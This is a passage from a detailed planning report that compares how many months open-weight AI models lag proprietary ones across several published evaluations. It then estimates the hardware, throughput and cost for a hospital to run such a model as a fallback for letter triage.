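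Those two results look inconsistent. Epoch AI has also calculated that the score of the best model available at any time, the *frontier*, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, proprietary models would need nearly seven months to gain 8 points (8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9).

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding that a model has caught up. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated them many times from randomly resampled benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as level with an earlier proprietary one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably a little weaker can pass that test. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months, which is close to what the yearly pace implies. The remaining difference may come from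 the timing of releases, because the frontier moves in jumps and the yearly pace is a smooth average.

The two measures can diverge, as they did for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026 and which has an ECI score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out five months earlier. Three days after K2.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 159.4. That left K2.6 almost 8 points behind, or 6.6 months of progress at the frontier's average pace, but its lag by matching dates had grown by only three days. The gap in points is the better guide to how much quality a user would lose by switching today, while the lag in months indicates which older proprietary model the fallback resembles.

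### Looking back and looking forward

A *backward-looking* lag is the time since proprietary models were first as good as today's best open-weight model. A hospital that depends on today's best proprietary model might prefer to know the *forward-looking* lag, the time until an open-weight model matches it, which can only be forecast.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. The backward-looking estimate put K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. For the forward-looking estimate, scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' scores until it reached the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April. That would happen in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos Preview's release. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave just under nine months. Epoch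 had no ECI score for Mythos Preview, so scaling01 had to estimate it, and all the forecasts assume that recent trends continue.

The forward-looking lag is longer here because Mythos Preview was well ahead of earlier models. A backward-looking lag does not measure how far the frontier has moved beyond the level the open-weight model has reached.

A backward-looking lag also depends on the day it is measured. Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, about a month more than on the day its weights came out. The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model.

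### The estimates of 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, produces its own combined score. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. Its next large evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), rated GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

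Other estimates come from tests of cyber-security skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), estimates that leading open-weight models trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber-only version of Epoch's index. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on it, matched the proprietary frontier from 6 to 7 months earlier.

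The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together in July, before Moonshot had released the weights. In one test, models had to work through a simulated company network in 32 steps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes did not say how many months K3 trails. Their overall score for K3 has a wide margin of error because it rests on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

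| Source | Date | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Matched dates on a general index, averaged over five months | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule; 8 points |
| WeirdML developers | Spring 2026 | Timed when models crossed thresholds on 17 benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Combined 16 benchmarks into one score | About 8 months |
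| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Combined 15 benchmarks into one score | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | Compared models on 70 short cyber tasks and on simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Used one cyber benchmark and one simulated network | Well below the frontier; no figure in months |
| scaling01 on Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Placed an estimated score between earlier frontier models | 4.4–5.3 months |
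| Barry on GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | Matched dates on a cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Matched earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |

### Why the estimates disagree

At least four evaluations have given different estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the leading models. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. On UK AISI's short cyber tasks, it matched a model from five months earlier. On UK AISI's simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not led the field in cyber skills even when it was new. CAISI's combined score put it eight months behind.

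DeepSeek's figure is the most flattering partly because developers choose which results to publish. Z.ai's figures are also more favorable than outside assessments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but two months later Barry placed the same model more than half a year behind. Z.ai had also put GLM-5.2's programming ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite command-line programs in another programming language.

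Without inventing any results, a company can raise its model's score on a public test by training the model on similar tasks. The score then rises faster than the model's general ability. The WeirdML developers suspect that this explains why the lag was almost twice as long on private tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test that companies are unlikely to have prepared for, in which models reason about photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that test.

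However, some private tests may overstate the lag. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. Companies that serve proprietary models can also see the questions in ARC-AGI, another private test, when someone runs it on their servers. If this access helped the proprietary models, they crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have.

The measured lag also depends on which skills are tested. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 is strong at both, but it did poorly on FrontierMath, scoring below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. An organisation that wants a fallback for programming could reasonably give more weight to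 the shorter lag, since the Artificial Analysis index is closer to its work.

The gap also depends on task length. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on UK AISI's short tasks but nearly seven months behind on the simulated network, where it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

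Faulty hosting can make an open-weight model look worse than it is. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often rent the model from another company instead of using the developer's own service. Those companies sometimes run models with subtle faults that lower the scores. CAISI avoided this by loading the weights onto cloud servers it managed itself, and checked the setup by reproducing some of the developers' published results.

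These faults distort measurements of the model, but they would also cause real problems for a hospital whose staff made the same mistakes. Even the wording of a prompt can matter. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for GLM-5.2, which asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. A hospital that reuses its old prompts with a new model may therefore get worse results than the benchmark scores suggest.

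### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro trails by eight months is one of the longest. CAISI is an American agency comparing American models with Chinese ones, so readers may suspect that it chose tests that favour the American models. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results. This would have kept it from dropping an inconvenient test afterwards, but it does not show that the five subjects tested (cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) represent ordinary work. A hospital, for example, would have chosen other subjects.

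Outsiders also cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI built it, keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train models on them, and had not published a detailed description when it reported V4 Pro's score. The gap was also wide on CTF-Archive, a public set of security puzzles. V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%, though CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest.

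Another objection is that CAISI capped the tokens a model could use on each attempt, which puts models that need more tokens to reach an answer at a disadvantage. CAISI ran the models in the same simple agent program and counted repeated input toward the cap at a small fraction of its length. It acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairs to real software, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of such settings. But the cap was the same for all models, and the proprietary ones would also gain from a higher limit. A hospital with a few machines of its own will have to limit tokens too, so a model that needs more of them is a worse fallback.

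The most important objection for planning is that a single score cannot describe a model whose ability varies by subject. CAISI gives its five subjects equal weight. V4 Pro nearly matches the leading models in mathematics but falls well short in cyber security, so its lag would shrink if mathematics counted for more and grow if cyber security did. CAISI defends its statistical model as simple and good at predicting results, but those qualities don't determine which subjects should count.

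CAISI also changed the mix of tests between the two evaluations. For GLM-5.2, it left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which V4 Pro had scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%. That change may explain some of the apparent narrowing of the gap from eight months to six.

These objections make eight months look like a high estimate of the lag for general use. They do not make DeepSeek's estimate of two months credible, because V4 Pro's weaknesses appear in several tests that DeepSeek left out of its report. Epoch's stricter rule, which uses a different set of benchmarks, puts the best open-weight models of the same period six months behind.

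### Whether the gap is closing

Kimi K3 revived the argument that open-weight models have nearly caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8, then seven weeks old, on 30 of them. It beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It came third in the Artificial Analysis index, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make a longer-term version of the argument. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading model of each. Catching up took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, when Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

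Three eras are not much evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which model marks the start of the agent era. If it starts with GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the study's tests, open-weight models took six months to catch up, and the catch-up time has fallen by less than a third. The method also measures the time to match the first model of an era, not the current one. OpenAI and Anthropic have released a new model every 51 days on average in the agent era, so they had already released more capable models by the time K2.6 passed Opus 4.5.

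Cloutier and colleagues also report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests but that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around Fable and partly to the limits of benchmarks. In *Import AI 465*, Clark found K3 brittle in a way that suggested Moonshot had tuned it to benchmarks. He co-founded Anthropic, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the joint British and American test gives his view some support. On the benchmark of 41 cyber tasks, K3 never reached the hardest level, while the best models reached it on 20 tasks on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that training on other models' outputs may be one cause of this uneven performance.

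The WeirdML developers think the lag in real work is probably longer than any test shows. Companies that prepare their models for public tests probably also prepare them, to a lesser extent, for the kinds of task in private ones. Companies with many business customers also learn from them which everyday tasks their models get wrong. The developers call this speculation, and some evidence suggests otherwise. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of financial research, and that 213 finance professionals ranked Tencent's Hy4 first without knowing which model had written each answer. Those results matter to a bank even if the same models trail in advanced mathematics.

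Estimates from the autumn are inconclusive. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's September estimate of four months. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimated that the lag could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms and American companies had made their models harder to copy. The November article also gives Artificial Analysis index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These scores are not comparable with K3's July score because Artificial Analysis had just rebuilt its index to prevent companies from training on most of the test.

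The 18-point gap and Raschka's 93 days for the same model can both be right if the frontier rose steeply during the autumn, because a model could then be three months behind the frontier and still far below it. The nine-month figure is a forecast about companies that have lost access to chips, and it may be wrong.

Whether the lag is shrinking depends on the measure. UK AISI found a shorter lag in cyber skills in 2026 than in 2025. On Epoch's general index, the average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026. On WeirdML, the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. The broad tests give little reason to expect the lag to vanish soon, and a planner would do better to assume about half a year than either extreme.

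### From months to failed tasks

Half a year sounds tolerable, but a manager needs to know how many letters the fallback will get wrong. CAISI's scores allow a rough conversion. Its method treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. A model has an ability θ and a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

The *odds* of success, p / (1 − p), are then e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. On the scale that CAISI used for V4 Pro, a 200-point increase in ability triples the odds.

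V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds of completing a task are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 completes a task 99% of the time, its odds are 99 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then about 7.9 to 1, a success rate of 89%.

The difference grows when a job has several steps that must all succeed. Over ten independent steps, GPT-5.5 would finish 90% of jobs (0.99 to the tenth power) and V4 Pro about 30%. The table shows the same calculation for easier and harder steps.

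| GPT-5.5, one step | V4 Pro, one step | GPT-5.5, ten steps | V4 Pro, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 99.88% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| 99.9% | 98.8% | 99% | 88% |
| 99% | 89% | 90% | 30% |
| 90% | 42% | 35% | Under 0.1% |

When failures are rare, V4 Pro fails about 12 times as often as GPT-5.5. Whether that matters depends on how easy the task is. If GPT-5.5 got one letter in 10,000 wrong, switching to V4 Pro would take the hospital with 2,000 letters a day from one error every five days to two or three a day. If GPT-5.5 got one in 100 wrong, the switch would raise daily errors from 20 to more than 200.

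The calculation assumes that the benchmark gap carries over to the hospital's letters, which are unlike anything in CAISI's tests. It also assumes that the steps are independent and that no errors are corrected. In practice, a model that understands a case at the start is more likely to get the later steps right, and an agent or staff member may notice and fix an error. Both would raise V4 Pro's 30%. The scores' margins of error alone put the ratio anywhere between about 10 and 16. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, so a hospital that chose its fallback in December would be comparing other models.

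CAISI's results also give a reason for caution, because the odds calculated from GPT-5.5's and V4 Pro's average scores differ by at most a factor of about five on the eight benchmarks where GPT-5.5 scored below 100%. This is partly because each benchmark mixes easy tasks that both models solve with hard ones that neither solves, which pulls the averages together. It may also mean that a single ability score describes V4 Pro poorly.

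The gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 varies widely by benchmark. On OTIS-AIME, a set of difficult school mathematics problems with whole-number answers, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. GLM-5.2 came out two months after V4 Pro, and CAISI rated its overall lag as shorter, yet it scored 42% on PortBench. An organisation that uses its fallback for short questions with clear answers might hardly notice the change of model, but a software team that needs whole programs rewritten would notice immediately.

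A lag in months does not show whether a fallback reaches the minimum service level its function requires. A model a year behind can be good enough at ranking letters if proprietary models already did it well a year ago. But if the best proprietary model only just manages a job, an open-weight model three months behind can fail at it. The lag is still useful for choosing candidates. If triage worked well with GPT-5 in August 2025, an open-weight model that CAISI rates level with GPT-5 is worth trying.

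The hospital can then try the candidate on old letters that doctors have marked as urgent and count how many it ranks too low. Fifty letters without a miss are too few, because the true miss rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence. To rule out a miss rate above 1% at the same confidence, the hospital needs about 300 urgent letters without a miss.

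## Working out the hardware one organisation needs

Even if a model ranks 300 urgent letters without a miss, the hospital needs a machine with enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to get through the day's work without keeping anyone waiting too long. Published speeds vary several-fold with the set-up, so a planner has to know how each one was measured.

Large models run on *accelerators*, processors designed for the arithmetic in AI models. Most are Nvidia graphics processors, often called cards. Each has its own fast memory: 80 GB on an H100, 141 GB on an H200, about 180 GB on a B200 and 288 GB on a B300. The GB200 combines B200s with an Nvidia central processor, and the GB300 does the same with B300s. Manufacturers usually put eight accelerators in a server.

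### How much memory a model takes

The weights of a model take up

memory = total parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

At 4 bits, each parameter takes half a byte. The table compares this rule with the size of the published files.

| Model | Total parameters | Rule at 4 bits | Published files | Documented hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB | 8 B300s or 16 B200s |
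| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 TB | 0.87 TB | 8 H200s or 8 B200s |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion | 0.53 TB | – | 8 accelerators |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 16 GB | 17.4 GB | 1 card with 24–32 GB |

The real files are about a tenth larger than the rule predicts. Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, gives K3's size as 1,560.94 GB, which is 160 GB more than predicted. Part of the excess comes from the 4-bit format, MXFP4, which adds about 6% because it stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every block of 32 numbers. Moonshot also left some of the model at 16 bits, according to a user's post on Hugging Face.

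For K3, the extra tenth changes which server to buy. Eight B200s have about 1.44 TB of memory, which by the rule is just enough for K3, but the actual files don't fit. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives a minimum of 16 B200s and says that K3 barely fits on one server with eight B300s, which has about 2.3 TB. Kimi K3.1 Pro has as many parameters as K3 and should need about the same hardware. According to Spheron, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, presumably for a busy public service. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a deployment guide, gives a minimum of eight GB300s and recommends several servers for production traffic.

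DeepSeek V4 Pro fits on one server. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* lists the April preview as a download of about 865 GB. The final August version is slightly larger, at 832 GiB (893 GB), according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813*. Mistral Large 4 should also fit on one server, since it is about the same size as Moonshot's older Kimi K2 Thinking, which runs on eight H200s according to Hugging Face's *Kimi-K2-Thinking Deployment Guide*. The 17.4 GB figure for Gemma 4 31B comes from an unofficial summary on cheatsheets.zip.

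These sizes exclude the *working context*, the intermediate results a model stores for every token in a conversation so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by LMSYS, the group behind the inference program SGLang, reports that K3 needs about 27 KB per token, plus a fixed 54 MB per conversation. With the usual way of dividing the model, every accelerator keeps its own copy of the per-token data, which takes about 2.7 GB on each accelerator for a conversation of 100,000 tokens.

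A Hugging Face user running K3 on 16 H200s reported room for 308,608 tokens of context in total. That is plenty for short letters but only enough for three conversations of 100,000 tokens. Capacity also depends on the software and the model version. NVIDIA limited the preview of V4 Pro to 86,016 tokens per request on eight H200s, but its set-up for the August version accepts more than a million on the same cards.

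### Speed for one user

To produce a token, an accelerator has to read all the active parameters from its memory. The rate at which it can read, its *memory bandwidth*, therefore limits the speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters.

Gemma 4 31B is not a mixture of experts, so the computer must read all 17.4 GB of the model from memory for every token. Apple's M4 Max chip reads 546 GB a second, which limits it to 31 tokens a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card, reads about 1,790 GB a second, which limits it to about 103. Gemma's 26-billion-parameter version, a mixture of experts, takes almost as much memory (15.6 GB at 4 bits) but uses only 4 billion parameters per token, so its limit on the Apple chip is around 270 tokens a second. Mixtures of experts therefore suit computers with plenty of fairly slow memory.

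The formula is much less useful for a model spread over many accelerators. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, or 52 GB at 4 bits. Sixteen GB300s together read about 128 TB a second, so the formula gives a limit of roughly 2,460 tokens a second, but vLLM measured 118.

The 52 GB figure is too low. By LMSYS's figures, K3's attention layers alone, which every token uses, take up about 72 GB. The true amount is probably around 100 GB, which would halve the limit, but 118 tokens a second is only about a tenth of even the lower limit. Most of the remaining time goes on coordination, because each token passes through 93 attention layers and 92 layers of experts, and the accelerators must exchange results along the way. LMSYS raised its own speed from 44 to 113 tokens a second by rewriting software, and the largest single gain came from faster communication between accelerators.

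*Speculative decoding* can speed up a model further. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, keeping those that fit its own predictions. This raised vLLM's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens a second. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. K3 accepted about 4.7 tokens per pass on programming and 2.6 on creative writing.

A planner should not use that result to triple the estimated output of a busy server. When many people use the server, checking wrong guesses takes time away from their requests. NVIDIA left speculative decoding off on its H200 set-ups for the August version of V4 Pro because it made them much slower.

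### Many users at once

To produce one token for one user, the accelerators read the active parameters and do a little arithmetic with them. If thirty people are waiting, the same read can serve all of them. This is called *batching*, and it is why a server's total output grows with the number of users. In an NVIDIA test, a 3-billion-parameter model on a Jetson Thor, a small computer for robots, produced 52 tokens a second for one user and a total of 273 for eight, or about 34 each.

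Mixtures of experts benefit less, because different users' tokens use different experts. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for a token. If experts were chosen at random for 54 users' tokens, the tokens would use about 557 different experts in total, and the accelerators would have to read 35 times as much expert data as for one user. The accelerators would still read the attention layers only once for all the users. On the 16 H200s, the Hugging Face user measured 16.8 tokens a second for one request and 147 in total for 54 at once, a ninefold increase. The median wait for an answer rose from 28 seconds to 60. These speeds are slow for K3, partly because H200s cannot calculate directly in its 4-bit format.

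### Why agents use so many tokens

A triage model reads a letter once and returns a label. An agent works in steps, and at each step it sends the model its instructions, the files it has opened and the results so far, so each request repeats most of the previous one and adds a little at the end. NVIDIA tests V4 Pro on recorded agent work in which the median request has 64,000 tokens of input and 400 of output. A task with fifty such steps sends the model 3.2 million input tokens, the same number as 2,000 letters of 1,600 tokens each.

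Servers avoid most of this work by keeping the results of earlier steps in memory. In NVIDIA's test, about 90% of the input was already there. But this requires enough memory for every agent's context. LMSYS replayed recorded programming sessions on eight GB300s and found that output collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions, when the contexts no longer fitted. Dividing each context among the accelerators, instead of copying it to all of them, increased the room for context from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million. The server then handled 48 sessions at a total of 541 tokens a second, or about 11 each.

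NVIDIA warns that V4 Pro takes minutes to begin answering a million-token request, so a hospital could use it to summarise a very long patient file overnight but not during a consultation.

### Five classes of hardware

| Hardware | What it can run | Speed | Power | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Models up to about 4 billion parameters | 17–23 tokens a second (0.5 billion parameters) | A few watts | Under $1,000 |
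| Laptop with 128 GB | 31 billion parameters, or a 120-billion mixture of experts | At most 31 (Gemma 4 31B) | Up to about 145 W | $5,000 |
| Workstation with one RTX 5090 | Up to about 40 billion parameters | Up to 385 (3 billion parameters); at most 103 (Gemma 4 31B) | 575 W for the card | $2,500 for the card |
| Server with eight B200s | DeepSeek V4 Pro, Mistral Large 4 | 912 output tokens a second for 32 requests (V4 Pro) | About 14 kW | $500,000 |
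| Two or more linked servers | Kimi K3 | 118 for one user, or 370 with speculative decoding (16 GB300s) | About 28 kW or more | $1 million or more |

The speeds marked "at most" are calculated limits, and the others are measurements. The costs are round planning figures that a buyer should replace with suppliers' quotes. The RTX 5090 price is from August 2025.

Phones are still very limited. *LM-METER* (Wang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured three generations of Alibaba's smallest Qwen models on a Google Pixel 8 Pro. The newest was the most accurate but solved only 42% of a set of school mathematics problems, and it ran 24% slower than the oldest. The Gemma models that Google makes for phones are larger and take 3 to 5 GB at 4 bits.

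A laptop-class chip can hold much more. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, note that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fits at 4 bits in the 128 GB of memory on an M4 Max. They tested the chip in a desktop, but Apple also sells it in laptops. They also found that data-centre accelerators deliver at least 1.4 times the accuracy per watt of local chips running the same model. They ran one request at a time, so the data centre's advantage is probably larger in normal use, when it can process many requests together.

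The workstation class extends well beyond gaming cards. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* includes instructions for running the 284-billion-parameter model of the same name on Nvidia's DGX Station, a desk-side machine with a single data-centre accelerator.

### What compression costs in quality

Developers increasingly train large models for 4-bit storage. According to Featherless, a hosting company, Moonshot began this with K3 at the fine-tuning stage, and DeepSeek released V4 Pro with its experts at 4 bits. A hospital that runs either model as published therefore loses no quality compared with the version that testers evaluated.

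The risk is greater when someone compresses a finished model, which Google says can lower its quality. Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Large 4, is available at 8 and 4 bits. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* recommends eight H200s for the 8-bit version and four B200s for the 4-bit one. Hugging Face's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512-NVFP4* describes the two as similar in general, but the 4-bit version does worse on contexts over 64,000 tokens and slightly worse on images. The publishers suggest that it does worse on images because they adjusted the compressed model mainly on text.

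A compressed model can therefore pass a test on short letters and still do badly on a long patient history or a scanned form. The hospital should run its 300 urgent letters through the exact compressed file it plans to use, and include some of the longest letters and some scanned ones.

### How soon frontier performance reaches a consumer card

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough for one consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. A copy of the text on Longterm Wiki gives a lag of 6 to 12 months for a single RTX 5090. Epoch compared models on four measures, including graduate-level science questions and a ranking based on users' votes. For the period since the RTX 5090 appeared, it included models of up to 40 billion parameters and found a lag of seven months.

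By late November 2026, Epoch had not updated this finding. Its May 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail by four months does not confirm it, because the models behind that estimate need whole servers. Epoch cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The four measures mostly test answers to single questions, which makes them a reasonable guide for letter triage but a poor one for agents that have to keep track of a task over fifty steps.

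### A billion tokens a day

If a large organisation's staff and software use a total of a billion input and output tokens a day, they average about 11,600 tokens a second. Use varies through the day, and if it peaks at three times the average, the organisation needs hardware that can process about 34,700 tokens a second.

Lambda, a cloud company, measured DeepSeek V4 Pro on one server with eight B200s. It kept 32 requests running at once, each with 8,192 tokens of input and 2,048 of output. The server processed 4,561 tokens a second in total, of which 912 were output. The number of servers is

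34,700 ÷ 4,561 = 7.6,

so the organisation needs eight, or nine with a spare. If only a tenth of the work is essential, the peak is 3,470 tokens a second and the answer is 0.76. One server is enough, and a second covers a breakdown.

The number of servers needed depends heavily on the ratio of input to output tokens. Lambda's test had four input tokens for every output token, and output tokens take longer to produce than input tokens take to process. If half of the billion tokens were output, the peak would be about 17,400 output tokens a second. At 912 output tokens a second per server, the organisation would need up to 19 servers.

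Agents change the answer in the other direction. With NVIDIA's median request of 64,000 tokens in and 400 out, a billion tokens a day is only about 15,500 requests, and the peak is about 216 output tokens a second. NVIDIA's four set-ups for the August version of V4 Pro produced between 13 and 69 output tokens a second per accelerator on this kind of work, so the organisation would need between half a server and just over two. Agents use a great many tokens, but most of them need little computation as long as the server still has the earlier results in memory. A planner should therefore record how many requests each function makes, with typical input and output lengths, because the total number of tokens alone is a poor guide to the hardware needed.

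Software also makes a large difference. LMSYS reached 2,633 tokens a second per accelerator with Kimi K3, a bigger model than V4 Pro, while Lambda's figure works out at 570. The peak of 34,700 tokens a second would need 14 accelerators at LMSYS's rate and 61 at Lambda's. But LMSYS used newer GB300s, a different mix of work and a set-up with at least 32 accelerators, and its engineers wrote the inference software. Lambda used a standard installation that a hospital could copy. Lambda rents out these servers, so it has a reason to make them look good, but it published the commands, and more simultaneous requests might have raised its figure. The lower figure is safer for an organisation without specialists like LMSYS's engineers.

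Users would notice a difference in speed. In Lambda's test, each request received 28.5 tokens a second. The wait for the first token averaged 1.2 seconds, but for one request in a hundred it was at least seven seconds. These speeds are fine for writing letters but would irritate a programmer.

### What the servers cost

A rough budget can start from a $500,000 server that lasts four years and electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The server's eight accelerators draw up to 8 kW, and its processors, fans and network parts bring the total to about 14 kW.

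| | Whole load | Essential tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, including a spare | 9 | 2 |
| Purchase | $4.5 million | $1 million |
| Maximum power | 126 kW | 28 kW |
| Electricity per year at full power | $166,000 | $37,000 |

Electricity, including cooling, is a small part of the cost, but staff can cost more than a server. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, or $600,000 a year at $120,000 each. A hospital with one or two servers would more likely have its existing on-call staff maintain them and accept slower repairs.

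Those staff would need to know the system well. The Hugging Face user had to fix two faults before K3 would run on the H200s, and gave up on vLLM because a bug made it load 130 GB of weights onto each card instead of 98. According to vLLM's deployment guide, one wrong setting on AMD accelerators can corrupt K3's output without an error message. A triage model with this fault would keep ranking letters, so the hospital should test it on its fifty letters with known rankings after every configuration change.

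Delivery times for servers vary with demand, so a buyer should get a delivery date in the contract. The building may also need new wiring and cooling, because the server draws as much power as several electric ovens. The server should not count as a fallback until it has handled the hospital's letters.

An organisation can also rent the hardware instead of buying it. Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) describes running K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. At that rate, two weeks would cost about $21,500 and a full year about $560,000. But this is a "spot" price, which means the cloud company can take the capacity back when it needs it.

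### Idle reserve or daily use

On the assumptions above, a server costs about $143,000 a year in wear and electricity. Running at full load all year at Lambda's speed, it would process about 144 billion tokens, or $1 per million. If it handles only the essential tenth, the cost is about $4 per million. Keeping a server idle for emergencies costs almost as much per year as running it.

Using the server daily also helps staff notice faults before an emergency. However, a server that is already full has no room for the essential work, so the organisation can give it jobs that can stop at any time, such as indexing old documents overnight. When the usual model fails, staff suspend those jobs and use the server for the essential functions.

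Switching off an idle server saves electricity, but the server then has to load the model before use. NVIDIA says loading V4 Pro takes 15 to 20 minutes on H200s and several hours on GB200s. The hospital had allowed half an hour for switching within its four-hour limit, so a GB200 system would have to keep the model loaded all the time.

### One large model or a smaller one

DeepSeek offers the choice within a single generation of models. V4 Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and V4 Pro has 49 billion. Spheron says that Flash fits on four H100s and delivers three to five times more output per dollar than Pro, but is less accurate on complex tasks. DeepSeek says, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro* on Hugging Face, that Flash reasons about as well as Pro when it is allowed to think for longer, but knows less and falls behind on the most complex agent work.

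The extra reasoning reduces the saving, because reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer and the server has to generate those tokens too. If Flash needs three times as many tokens as Pro to reach the same answer, an advantage of three to five times shrinks to between 1 (no advantage) and 1.7 times. The hospital should compare the cost per correctly ranked letter, including the reasoning tokens.

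For triage, a much smaller model may be enough. Suppose the hospital already owns a workstation with an RTX 5090 and runs Gemma 4 31B on it at 50 tokens a second, half the calculated limit. The model takes about one second to read a letter and two seconds to write a short answer of 100 tokens, so it can process the day's 2,000 letters one at a time in 100 minutes. If staff take two and a half hours to notice an outage, decide what to do and switch to the workstation, 500 letters will be waiting. The workstation can clear these, and the letters that arrive meanwhile, in about half an hour, which is within the four-hour limit.

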